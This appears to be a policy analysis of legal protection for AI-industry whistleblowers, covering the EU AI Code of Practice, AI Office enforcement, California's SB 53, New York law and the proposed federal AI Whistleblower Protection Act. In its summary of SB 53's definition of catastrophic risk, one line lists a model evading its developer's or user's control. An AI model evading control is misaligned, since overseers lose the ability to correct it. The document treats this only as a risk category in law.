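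Two industry position papers in the German parliament's lobby register show the same pattern. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* objects to six-monthly assessments of companies' safety frameworks and to a fixed share of engineering hours, among other things, but not to Commitment 18. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* spends five pages on the draft and asks the drafters to make outside testing optional and remove the reporting of near misses, but does not object to Commitment II.13.

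This silence is weak evidence that companies found the whistleblower provisions acceptable. The drafters received 336 responses to their survey on the second draft alone and also met companies in private workshops, so some companies may have objected through those channels. The drafters' notes don't make clear whether any did. They say the duty to publish model reports was relaxed because providers had found it too burdensome, but they attribute the concerns behind the shortened whistleblower commitment only to "stakeholders", without saying whether these included companies.

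Some of the industry's general arguments would apply to whistleblower clauses, although nobody made that connection. The Disruptive Competition Project argued that a code that goes beyond the AI Act puts its signatories at a disadvantage to companies that refuse to sign. This argument is serious for outside testing, which costs money and can delay a release. It is much weaker against a promise not to punish people who report dangers, because a company that wasn't planning to punish them gives up very little by making that promise.

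The same post called for the code to state "unequivocally" that it has no effect outside the EU. If the code said so, the Californian employee would lose the only part of these European rules that might protect her from retaliation.

### Whistleblowers in other codes

Other major AI codes offer whistleblowers even less. The Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima code contain no provision for them, although both encourage companies to help outsiders find and report flaws in their models. The same is true of two national codes from 2023, Canada's voluntary code for advanced generative AI and the commitments that the White House obtained from seven American companies.

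The Seoul, Hiroshima and White House texts treat insiders as a security problem. All three include safeguards against "insider threats", such as an employee who steals a model's weights. The EU code also addresses this real danger. But monitoring staff closely to stop theft can also reveal who has been talking to a regulator, which makes it more important for a code with security rules to protect whistleblowers.

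The EU code's drafters counted the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima code among the sources for their first draft. Neither offered a model for a whistleblower clause, which may help explain why they began with the Directive. Whoever drafts the next code will at least have Commitment 18 and Commitment II.13 as models.

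## Can a promise in a code bind a company, and does it add to the law?

A promise in a code of practice rarely binds a company by itself. It can gain legal force if a regulator relies on it, if it becomes part of a worker's contract, if the company misleads customers or investors about it, or if a statute penalises developers for breaking their own published rules. Of these routes, only a contract lets a dismissed worker bring her own claim.

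Suppose the engineer's employer signed the EU code and told its staff in its whistleblower policy that it would never punish anyone for reporting a systemic risk. She writes to the AI Office about the skipped biological-weapons tests, and the company fires her. The table lists who might be able to act.

| Route | Who can act | What they must show | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, through the AI Office | The company intentionally or negligently broke the Act, or failed to meet a formal request under it | Corrective measures, or a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
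| Contract | The worker | The promise was part of her contract, the company broke it, and she lost something as a result | Usually compensation |
| Binding waiver | The worker, when the company sues her | The company gave up the right it is trying to enforce | The company's claim fails |
| Consumer law | Consumer authorities, and in some places customers or consumer groups | The company misled customers about something that mattered to their decisions | Orders to stop, fines or refunds |
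| Securities law | The SEC or investors | The company misled investors about something important, usually knowingly or recklessly; investors must also show a loss | Penalties, or damages for investors |
| California's SB 53 | The state Attorney General | A large developer broke its own safety framework | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

### What the AI Office can do about a broken promise

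When inviting signatures, the European Commission said that companies signing the EU code "signal their intent to adhere" to it. Breaking the code is not in itself a ground for a fine. *Article 101* of the AI Act lists four grounds: breaking the Act's relevant provisions, failing to answer a request for information properly, ignoring a measure the Commission has requested, and refusing access to a model for evaluation.

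The AI Office would therefore have to connect the engineer's dismissal to one of these. Article 55 requires the company to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the Office could argue that a company that punishes people for reporting those risks is not doing so properly. Several dismissals would be better evidence than one, which might not be enough because the company could point to its outside evaluators and other ways of learning about dangers.

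It might work better for the AI Office to formally ask the company how it protects staff who report risks. A company that described a policy it routinely ignored would be supplying misleading information, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that inaccurate answers can themselves lead to fines. The AI Office would then need to prove only that the answer was misleading and that the company was at least negligent, not that the dismissal had made any model more dangerous. There is no public evidence that the AI Office has tried this.

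A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Before fining a company, the Commission must give it the preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A code can also affect the size of a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take code commitments into account. In its guidelines for model providers, the European Commission (2025) says it may treat commitments a company has implemented as a mitigating factor. A company that signed the code and then retaliated against a whistleblower would probably not have its fine reduced for its promise.

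### The limits of the EU code's legal effect

Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could find that a company kept every commitment and still broke the Act. A company can also break a commitment but satisfy the Act in some other way. According to the European Commission, only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at its request, create a "presumption of conformity", so CSET is wrong to describe the code's benefit that way. The Commission regards the code as a temporary tool until those standards exist.

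The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the EU AI Act, confirmed in July 2026 that codes of practice have "limited legal effect". It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Commission could have used that power to extend a whistleblower clause to companies that refused to sign, such as Meta. It can now write common rules of its own only if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have already endorsed the current code.

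If harmonised standards replace the code, its whistleblower provisions will disappear unless the standards bodies copy them. A clause in a standard would carry more legal weight than the same clause in the code, so people who want stronger protection should probably watch the standards bodies as closely as the code's next review.

The code can still influence companies that haven't signed it. Gil Gasiola (2025), in *The GPAI Code of Practice*, predicted that it could become a regulatory benchmark even if some companies stayed out. This seems to be happening. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Officials could ask Meta how its treatment of staff compares with Measure 8.3. Meta would have little to explain, because that measure only gives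 examples of a healthy risk culture. It would have more to explain if the measure contained a firm commitment.

### The AI Office's powers and staff

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require safety measures and, in serious cases, ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In an FAQ, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only when these are not sufficient. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, so officials may not yet be able to do much if an employee reports a problem with an older model.

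The first formal requests went out on 24 August, each titled "Simple request for information", though Mätzler found them less simple than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler writes that the AI Office's supervision had been very cooperative until then. Journalists reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, but did not report any questions about the treatment of staff.

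The 36-person unit that evaluates models can call on outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. The European Parliament and Council have also added a sentence to the AI Act entitling the AI Office to "adequate resources", but this is subject to the normal budget procedure, so it does not guarantee a particular number of staff.

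These experts can judge whether a company tested its model properly, but they are less suited to working out why an engineer lost her job. That requires interviewing managers, reading performance reviews and comparing her with colleagues. The AI Office is more likely to enforce a promise it can check from documents, such as a commitment to publish a policy or to answer reports within three months.

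The worker can't make the AI Office act. The Future of Life Institute explains that only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, but national market surveillance authorities can ask it to use its powers, and businesses that build on a model can file a formal complaint. A majority of the scientific panel can also issue an alert, after which the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. The institute thinks these routes may prove important because the Commission has promised to place more trust in companies that sign the code. That promise is also a good reason to protect employees who know when the trust is misplaced.

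### Promises a worker could take to court

The engineer is not a party to the code. Her employer's own whistleblower policy would help her more, because a promise in a staff policy can become part of an employment contract. Courts tend to look at how definite the promise is, whether the employer told staff about it, and whether it reserved the right to change it. Many American employers state that their handbooks are not contracts, and such a disclaimer could defeat her claim.

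A binding promise not to retaliate would matter most in the United States, where most private employees work "at will", meaning that their employer can dismiss them for any reason that no law or contract forbids. The promise would be an important exception to this rule. An employee who relied on it would still have to prove that the company dismissed her because of her report, without the presumption of retaliation that helps whistleblowers under the EU Directive. If she won, a court would be more likely to award her money than to give her the job back.

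A binding waiver is simpler. The company gives up, in writing, its right to enforce confidentiality or non-disparagement terms against people who report dangers. OpenAI did something similar in 2024 when it released most of its former employees from their promises not to criticise it. If a company sues despite its waiver, the worker can show the waiver to the court. However, the waiver does not prevent the company from dismissing her, so she would also need separate protection against dismissal.

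A code can create these rights indirectly by committing signatories to write the promises into their employment contracts and exit agreements, but it can't create them by itself. California courts, for example, let employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy, but the policy must come from a constitution, statute or regulation, and a voluntary code is none of these. A code also can't protect the engineer from people who never signed it, such as a business partner whose trade secrets appear in the documents she sent.

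### False statements to customers and investors

Governments have sometimes used consumer law to enforce voluntary promises. The US Federal Trade Commission brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary schemes under which American firms promised to protect Europeans' personal data. Consumer law could apply in the same way to an AI company that advertises that it follows the EU code while ignoring it.

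This route works poorly for whistleblower promises because the false statement must matter to customers. Someone choosing a chatbot might care whether the company tests for dangerous capabilities, but probably knows nothing about its retaliation policy. The usual remedy is also an order to stop making the claim, which would not help the engineer.

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company can be found to have misled consumers if it advertises that it is bound by a code and then breaks a commitment in it. The commitment must be firm and verifiable rather than aspirational, and the breach must be likely to affect an average consumer's decision. The examples in Measure 8.3 would probably fail the first test. The promise in the code's third draft not to retaliate would probably have passed it, but a consumer authority would still have had to show that breaking the promise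 was likely to affect consumers' decisions.

Investors have more reason to care, since a company that silences its engineers may be hiding expensive problems. But American courts often treat general statements about ethics as aspirations that no sensible investor relies on. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Hewlett-Packard's shareholders on these grounds, even though the chief executive had broken the ethics code the company had promoted. A specific statement, such as "we have never dismissed anyone for reporting a safety risk", would be easier to prove false.

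Both kinds of law therefore give companies a reason to keep their promises vague. Whoever drafts a code can counteract this by insisting on specific promises.

### Breaking a published safety framework

California has a more direct way to enforce what companies write. Under *§ 22757.15* (2025) of the California Business and Professions Code, part of SB 53, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" owes a civil penalty that depends on the severity of the violation. The Attorney General doesn't have to show that the company deceived or harmed anyone.

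In the engineer's case, skipping the biological-weapons tests would be a violation if the company's framework promised them. Dismissing her would be a second violation only if the framework also included the company's promise not to retaliate. This rule doesn't cover most of what a developer promises in an ordinary staff policy. A code could close that gap by committing signatories to include their whistleblower promises in their safety frameworks, which would make them enforceable in California without any change to the law.

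The penalty is small for these companies. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis published by the California Legislature. A large developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for a single violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The state receives the money. A dismissed employee would have to use a separate part of SB 53, which lets internal whistleblowers sue over retaliation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

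The rule could also discourage good promises. A company's lawyers might advise it to leave whistleblowers out of the framework, because it can't be liable for breaking a promise it never made. If every signatory had to make the same promise, a company could not avoid that liability by promising less than its competitors.

### Would a clause just duplicate the law?

For staff in the EU who report breaches of the AI Act, a whistleblower clause would mostly repeat the Directive, and repeating it has drawbacks. Every member state has its own version of the Directive, and a single text will match some of them badly, so a company might follow the code and overlook a stricter national rule. The code could also conflict with laws elsewhere. An American developer might promise not to punish an employee who sends technical documents to the AI Office, but a prosecutor could still charge the employee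 if sending them broke US export controls.

Drafters can solve most of these problems in a sentence or two by stating that the code adds to people's legal rights and that any stricter law prevails. The duplication argument also applies only where the law already covers the situation. General law offers very little protection to an engineer in California who tells the AI Office about a lawful but dangerous release, so a promise to protect her would duplicate almost nothing.

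Deciding who should judge a broken promise is harder. National courts hear retaliation claims, with witnesses and rules of evidence, whereas the AI Office supervises models. If both examined the same employee's dismissal, they might disagree, and a company that had won in court would reasonably object if the AI Office treated the dismissal as evidence of a bad risk culture.

The AI Office could largely avoid this by judging the company's system for handling reports and leaving individual disputes to the courts. It could check whether the company has a reporting channel, how quickly the company replies, and how many of the people who reported a risk left within a year. This information would not prove retaliation in any one case, but it could help officials decide where to investigate.

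### Does the AI Act allow it?

Industry groups argue that the code should not go beyond the Act. The Disruptive Competition Project complained that the third draft required outside assessments that lawmakers had explicitly rejected when they negotiated the Act. If drafters can add requirements that lawmakers rejected, the negotiations matter much less. The Commission has also described the code as creating no new obligations.

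Whistleblower protection is different because lawmakers included it in the Act. Supporters can say that a whistleblower clause in a code therefore follows the legislature's wishes. Opponents can answer that legislators chose in Article 87 to protect reports of infringements and left out reports of dangers that break no law.

The supporters have the better argument, at least for a narrow clause. Article 56 of the EU AI Act, *Codes of Practice*, requires the AI Office to aim for codes that cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, so these obligations are a minimum. It also says codes should cover measures and procedures for assessing and managing systemic risks. A company learns about such risks partly from its staff, so a promise not to punish staff who report them fits this description well. A promise to let staff criticise the company on any subject would not fit it, even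 if such a promise were desirable.

The argument that the drafters exceeded their mandate is also weaker against a voluntary text, since a company that agrees with it can refuse to sign. It still has some force because the AI Office compares the measures of companies that don't sign with the code.

### Would companies refuse to sign?

The Disruptive Competition Project warned that companies would sign only if the code stuck closely to the Act. Gil Gasiola argued that requiring companies to accept every chapter would prevent fragmentation but conflict with the code's voluntary nature, and could deter some from signing. A strong whistleblower clause would achieve little if it drove away the companies whose staff most needed it.

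No public evidence shows that the whistleblower provisions in the earlier drafts would have deterred companies from signing. Companies that refuse to sign face closer scrutiny from the AI Office, and one that accepted this just to avoid promising not to punish whistleblowers would attract a good deal of suspicion.

Drafters who were still worried could put the whistleblower commitments in a separate chapter. Companies can already sign only some chapters, as xAI did with the one on safety and security, although they lose the benefits of the code for the subjects they leave out. A separate chapter would let a reluctant company keep its other commitments, and everyone could see which companies had refused. But it would also make refusing easier, so it would be best as a fallback.

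### Better notice or false reassurance?

Supporters of a clause say it would tell workers about rights they might not otherwise discover. EU employers with at least 50 workers must already explain how to report externally, so the benefit there is modest. It would be larger at small companies and in offices outside the EU, where staff may not know that the AI Office accepts reports from them.

A notice can also mislead. Suppose the engineer in California reads that her employer "does not retaliate against anyone who reports systemic risks", and that the promise comes from a European code. She may assume that a court will protect her. She reports a risk, is dismissed, and then learns that the AI Office can't give her compensation and that the handbook says it isn't a contract. She might have been better off without the promise, because she would then have asked a lawyer first or reported anonymously.

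This objection is serious if the clause is vague, but much less serious if the notice clearly explains the clause's limits. A company could tell each worker which promises she can enforce in court, which ones only a regulator can act on, and where to get independent advice before she reports. Few companies would volunteer such a notice, which is a reason for a code to specify its contents.

A promise in a code can falsely reassure the public too. The European Commission expects signatories to benefit from "increased trust" because they are open about their measures. If a company earns some of that trust with a whistleblower policy that nobody checks, the code could reduce scrutiny without making anyone safer. The AI Office could guard against this by asking for figures on reports and outcomes before it gives a company credit for its policy.

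### Are codes really quicker to change?

Member states took until 2024 to write the 2019 Whistleblowing Directive into national law, whereas the code's drafters produced four versions in eight months. So a code could in principle start protecting people who report a new danger much sooner than a new directive could.

But lawmakers can also move quickly. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council adopted it about eight months later, in July. A new version of the code also binds nobody automatically. The Commission says it will invite signatories to sign any updated text, so a company could stay with the old version or leave. A code can also lose protections quickly. The separate commitment on whistleblowers disappeared from the code within those same eight months, and far fewer people noticed than would have if a parliament had repealed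 a law.

A smaller, easier change would be for the AI Office to explain what it expects of a company under Measure 8.3, perhaps including an anonymous channel and deadlines for replies. It could do this by issuing guidance on what the code's terms mean, or through the European Commission taskforce it chairs, in which signatories discuss how to apply the code consistently. Guidance would not turn the examples into duties, but companies would know what officials planned to ask about.

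### Staff outside the EU

The Future of Life Institute explains that the AI Act covers any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Directive's protection for workers is narrower. An American developer can therefore be required to give the AI Office an honest account of its tests, while the workers in California who ran those tests probably have no European protection if they report that the account is false.

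A code can cover staff outside the EU because it rests on the company's consent. The Disruptive Competition Project wanted the EU code to state that it has no extraterritorial scope, and the EU indeed shouldn't rewrite Californian employment law. But a company that promises not to punish its own staff isn't having a foreign law imposed on it. The EU also has a legitimate interest in the promise, since Europeans use the model and most of what the AI Office needs to know about it may be in San Francisco.

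The promise would be weaker in California than in Europe. The AI Office could treat retaliation in California as evidence about how the company manages risk, but it could not order the company to rehire anyone. An American court would probably ignore the code unless the company had repeated the promise to its staff. The annual notice to workers is therefore important, because it could turn a statement to a foreign regulator into a promise that a Californian judge might enforce.

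### Dangers that break no law

*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* turned to codes of conduct and whistleblower protection to make private industry more accountable because legislators were reluctant to deal with AI. That reason for relying on companies' own commitments is weaker now that the EU, California and New York have all passed laws on advanced models.

A code can still protect people who report dangers that legislators haven't anticipated, even if the underlying conduct is legal. The example in Measure 8.3 already does this in a weak form. Opponents can fairly reply that a promise is most needed and hardest to enforce in these cases, because a worker who reports a lawful danger usually has no statute to protect her if the company breaks its promise. A clause that commits the company to amend her contract would protect her far more than one that merely describes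 good behaviour.

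## What protections have lawmakers written specifically for AI workers?

A statute can protect workers even if their employer hasn't signed a code or promised them anything, and it lets them bring their own claims in court. California gave some AI workers this protection in SB 53. New York relies mainly on its general whistleblower law, which already protects workers who report dangers that break no rule. Senators from both parties have proposed a federal law that would protect far more people than SB 53 does, though it also has gaps.

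### How California arrived at SB 53

The expert report that California's governor commissioned, published in June 2025, set out the main choices for a whistleblower law without recommending a particular one. Lawmakers had to decide whether to protect only employees or outsiders too, whether to cover dangers as well as breaches of law, and which people or agencies a worker could report to. The experts deliberately left aside enforcement and non-disclosure agreements, although OpenAI's exit agreements had shown a year earlier how much contracts can matter.

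The legislature had already tried once, in 2024, with SB 1047, which would have let employees report breaches to the state's Labor Commissioner or Attorney General. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, mainly because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. Its successor, SB 53, was more modest. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the bill at first had two parts, a public computing cluster and protections for whistleblowers. Its transparency requirements were added later.

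### Who SB 53 protects

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives special protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". How many people this includes is unclear. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), explains that a narrow reading would cover only the team that handles catastrophic risks. A broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security, because one type of critical safety incident is a theft of model weights that causes a loss of property.

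The institute thinks the law probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but courts may have to decide. An engineer who runs biological-weapons tests is probably protected under either reading. A colleague who maintains the software for those tests can't be sure she is, and she has to decide whether to report without a court ruling to guide her.

The employer must also have trained, or begun to train, a model above the law's computing threshold. As of January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have done so, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The number has probably grown since, but developers don't always publish how much computing power they use, so some workers may not know whether the law applies to their company. Once a company crosses the threshold, its staff can also report dangers from its smaller general-purpose models.

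These sections don't protect freelance testers or the staff of outside evaluation firms, although a contractor who works full time for one company might persuade a court that she is an employee. SB 53 also lacks the EU Directive's protection for relatives. The institute considers this gap a strong deterrent to whistleblowing in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

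### What counts as a catastrophic danger

A covered employee may report either a breach of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

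- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition leaves out some serious dangers. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a cyberattack directed by a person would not count, however large, and neither would hundreds of deaths that happened separately. The institute found no precedent for the casualty threshold in similar laws, and worries that it will discourage reports because nobody can calculate such risks precisely. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, likewise calls the threshold arbitrary and hard to prove.

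Luskin also objects that an employee should not have to wait for a disaster before reporting a concern. But SB 53 lets a covered employee report a danger before it hurts anyone, as long as she has reasonable cause to believe it exists. The law's list of critical safety incidents determines which jobs qualify for protection, not what must happen before an employee can report.

The threshold also matters less at the largest companies, because staff there can report a breach of the company's published safety framework without estimating how many people might die. Workers need the danger provision mainly when the framework doesn't cover the problem or the company's revenue is too low for the framework rules to apply.

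An employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in would have been in a more difficult position. The break-in was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is on the list, but she would also have needed good grounds to expect dozens of casualties or a billion dollars in damage. No one has reported harm on that scale from the attack.

### The anonymous channel

Large developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

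This is stricter than the EU Directive on both feedback and anonymity. If the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring had used a channel like this, the company's directors would have seen the warning and the executives' answer.

An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 bans retaliation against her only if she has reasonable cause to believe it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her. The legislature could fix this by using the same test for both.

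Companies must tell covered employees about these rights, through a permanent notice at work or in writing every year. Employees who receive the annual notice must acknowledge it.

### What a court can do

A covered employee can sue if her employer retaliates. She must first show that her report probably contributed to the action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. That is a higher standard than in most civil cases, which helps her considerably.

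She can also ask for a temporary order before the case is decided, perhaps to get her job back. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct might frighten her colleagues into silence, and the order stays in force during any appeal. Because a retaliation case can last for years, the order may be worth more to her than damages at the end.

The new sections mention legal fees but not back pay or compensation. Luskin expects this to cause more litigation, whereas the institute thinks a successful whistleblower is entitled to damages. The institute is probably right, because the statute preserves remedies under other California laws, but an explicit list of remedies would have meant workers didn't have to argue the point. Luskin also points out that SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, which may require an employee to argue her case in private.

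The state's maximum penalty for breaking a safety framework is a hundred times its maximum for retaliating against an employee who reports the breach.

A report may not lead to action even if the employee who made it is well protected. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken a law, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. From January 2027, the Attorney General must send lawmakers anonymised information about covered employees' reports every year, which could supply some of the figures that companies don't publish.

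### The late amendments and the case for a narrower law

SB 53 still protected contractors in July 2025 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Amendments in early September removed that protection, less than a month before Newsom signed the bill. In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that month, the committee listed the removal among several changes made to meet opponents' concerns and warned that it would leave outside testers and auditors unprotected. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the late amendments also weakened safeguards critics had sought.

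After the changes, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, CCIA and TechNet, still told the committee that the bill needlessly rewrote whistleblower law for a single industry. They argued that existing law sensibly protects reports of illegal acts, because everyone can tell roughly what is illegal. But researchers who try new things often disagree about what is risky, and a phrase like "specific and substantial danger" means different things to different people.

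The argument about clarity has some merit, because an engineer and her manager could honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous. But the law only stops the company from punishing the engineer for reporting her view to the people the statute names. It doesn't punish the company for being wrong about the danger. The trade groups' claim that existing laws cover AI safety is weaker. They cited a Labor Code section on unsafe working conditions and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, neither of which applies to most AI risks.

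A better defence of the narrow text is that people whose job is to manage these risks will make better-informed reports, as the Institute for Law & AI acknowledges. Other employees also keep their general right to report breaches of the law, including SB 53. This may justify leaving out a salesperson who only partly understands a test result, but it doesn't justify leaving out contractors, because companies often hire them to do this kind of testing.

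Anthropic supported the bill and listed its "clear whistleblower protections" among the reasons. In its letter to the committee, it argued that companies under growing competitive pressure might otherwise cut back their voluntary safety programmes. Anthropic, a leading developer, evidently found these rules acceptable, though it wrote before anyone had tested them in court.

### New York's different route

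New York's RAISE Act originally included protections for workers. Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* noted that the bill protected employees without using the word "whistleblower". As late as September 2025, the California committee's analysis described the bill as also covering contractors, with penalties of $10,000 per violation. The enacted law doesn't seem to include these protections. New York's summary of the law, which takes effect in January 2027, mentions public safety disclosures and incident reports but no rights for workers.

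This matters less in New York than elsewhere, because Section 740 of the state's Labor Law already protects employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to the public. A worker who wins can get her job and lost pay back, and a court can add punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful or malicious. She must usually try to tell her employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as when she fears that someone will destroy evidence. New York is good evidence that general law can protect AI workers, since a freelance tester there has better protection than one in California, which passed a law specifically for AI workers.

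In September 2026, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal, where they can remain anonymous. Clark (2026), in *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out*, described the state as soliciting complaints. The RAISE Act wasn't yet in force, so the invitation relied on other laws. According to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), these include the SHIELD Act, which requires reasonable data security, and the office's wider civil powers over privacy, hacking and fraud. From January, James will also be able to sue companies for breaking the RAISE Act.

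The invitation is open to any worker with inside knowledge and names no company. It provides an external channel for reports but no new protection against retaliation. An engineer in San Francisco could send James a report, but she would probably have to rely on California or federal law for protection if her employer found out.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill is S. 1792 in the Senate and H.R. 3460 in the House. Grassley had written to OpenAI's chief executive in 2024 about the company's restrictive agreements, according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

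The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* has no computing or revenue threshold. It applies to employers in almost any business and covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report three kinds of problem:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology
- a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI
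- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

The bill could therefore protect a nurse who thinks her hospital is ignoring a dangerous flaw in its diagnostic AI, as well as an engineer at a leading developer. Both would need only a reasonable belief that the problem existed. They could report it to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress, or to a supervisor or colleague with authority to deal with it. The bill doesn't protect people who go to journalists.

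A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could go to federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. No contract could remove these rights, and an employer could not force her into arbitration first.

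The bill gives workers up to six years to go to court, and in some cases up to ten. But they can go to court only after complaining to the Department of Labor, under a procedure taken from an aviation whistleblower law that has a 90-day deadline. As the bill is written, a worker who waited four months to complain could apparently lose her claim years before the deadline for going to court. Congress could prevent this by setting a longer deadline for the first complaint.

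Californian trade groups' complaint about subjective wording would apply even more strongly to the federal bill, because the bill sets no minimum number of casualties. The best answer is that the US government has used the bill's test for decades. Sayidali and colleagues write that courts applying it to federal employees have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak up.

### The problem of an "appropriate" response

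In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a paper for AIWI and the AI risk think tank CARMA, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) suggested detailed amendments to the bill. They want Congress to delete the phrase about an employer failing to respond appropriately. The law for federal employees protects reports of the danger itself, but under the AI bill, protection also depends on the employer's response. They fear that companies will use any response, however superficial, to argue that the worker was never protected.

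They may overstate how much a worker would have to prove, since the bill also protects her if she reasonably but wrongly believes that the response was inadequate. Someone who reports a danger immediately has a bigger problem. Suppose the engineer discovers on Monday that a model can design a pathogen, and tells her manager that afternoon. The company hasn't failed to respond, because it hasn't yet had a chance to. If it dismissed her on Tuesday, its lawyers could argue that her report didn't concern an "AI violation". The phrase fits what the two OpenAI employees reported much better, because they say that executives heard their warning and added no safeguards.

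Deleting a few words would solve this and make the bill match its supporters' usual description. Even Sayidali and colleagues, three of whom had also written the proposed amendments, say simply in their August article that the bill protects people who disclose a danger.

The bill also covers breaches of federal law but not state law. An engineer who reported that her company had broken SB 53 would have to show that the case also involved a federal breach, a security lapse or a mishandled danger. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws, which makes sense while the states are passing most of the rules.

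### The defence bill and the Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so an amendment to it is more likely to get a vote than a separate bill. The Armed Services Committee's text, the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), went to the full Senate on 15 June. Sayidali and colleagues praise the amendment for extending protection to contractors, but Grassley's original bill also covers them. The amendment had not become law by early December.

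The Great American AI Act, a much wider bipartisan proposal, was still a draft in August. It also has whistleblower protections, though Sayidali and colleagues praise it with more reservations than they do Grassley's bill. They say all three texts use a reasonable-belief test, protect internal and external reports, and prevent companies from forcing whistleblowers into arbitration. Any of these proposals that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

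A federal law could also weaken workers' protection in some states. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a broad federal AI statute might remove California's anonymous reporting channel without creating another. Whistleblower groups that supported Grassley's bill wrote to Congress in December 2025 to oppose overriding state law.

### Silencing agreements, unpaid testers and equity

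Sayidali and colleagues identify three gaps in the federal proposals. One is that the proposals would stop a company from enforcing a silencing agreement against a whistleblower but not from asking staff to sign one. In March 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found that broad agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced. Securities regulators already treat such an agreement as a violation in itself, and Gitau and colleagues would copy that rule.

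SB 53 does better on this point because it bars developers from even entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. An employee who has read her annual notice should know this, although a frightening contract may still influence her more than a workplace poster does.

Another gap in the federal bill concerns people the developer doesn't pay. Evaluation groups sometimes test a model under a partnership rather than a paid contract. If their staff discovered that a company had published only its favourable results, and the company retaliated by cutting off their access, the bill would give them no claim. Gitau and colleagues suggest covering anyone who receives access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. This limit is sensible because the company knows who these people are and has chosen to give them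 access. An academic who tests the public version of a chatbot would still be unprotected.

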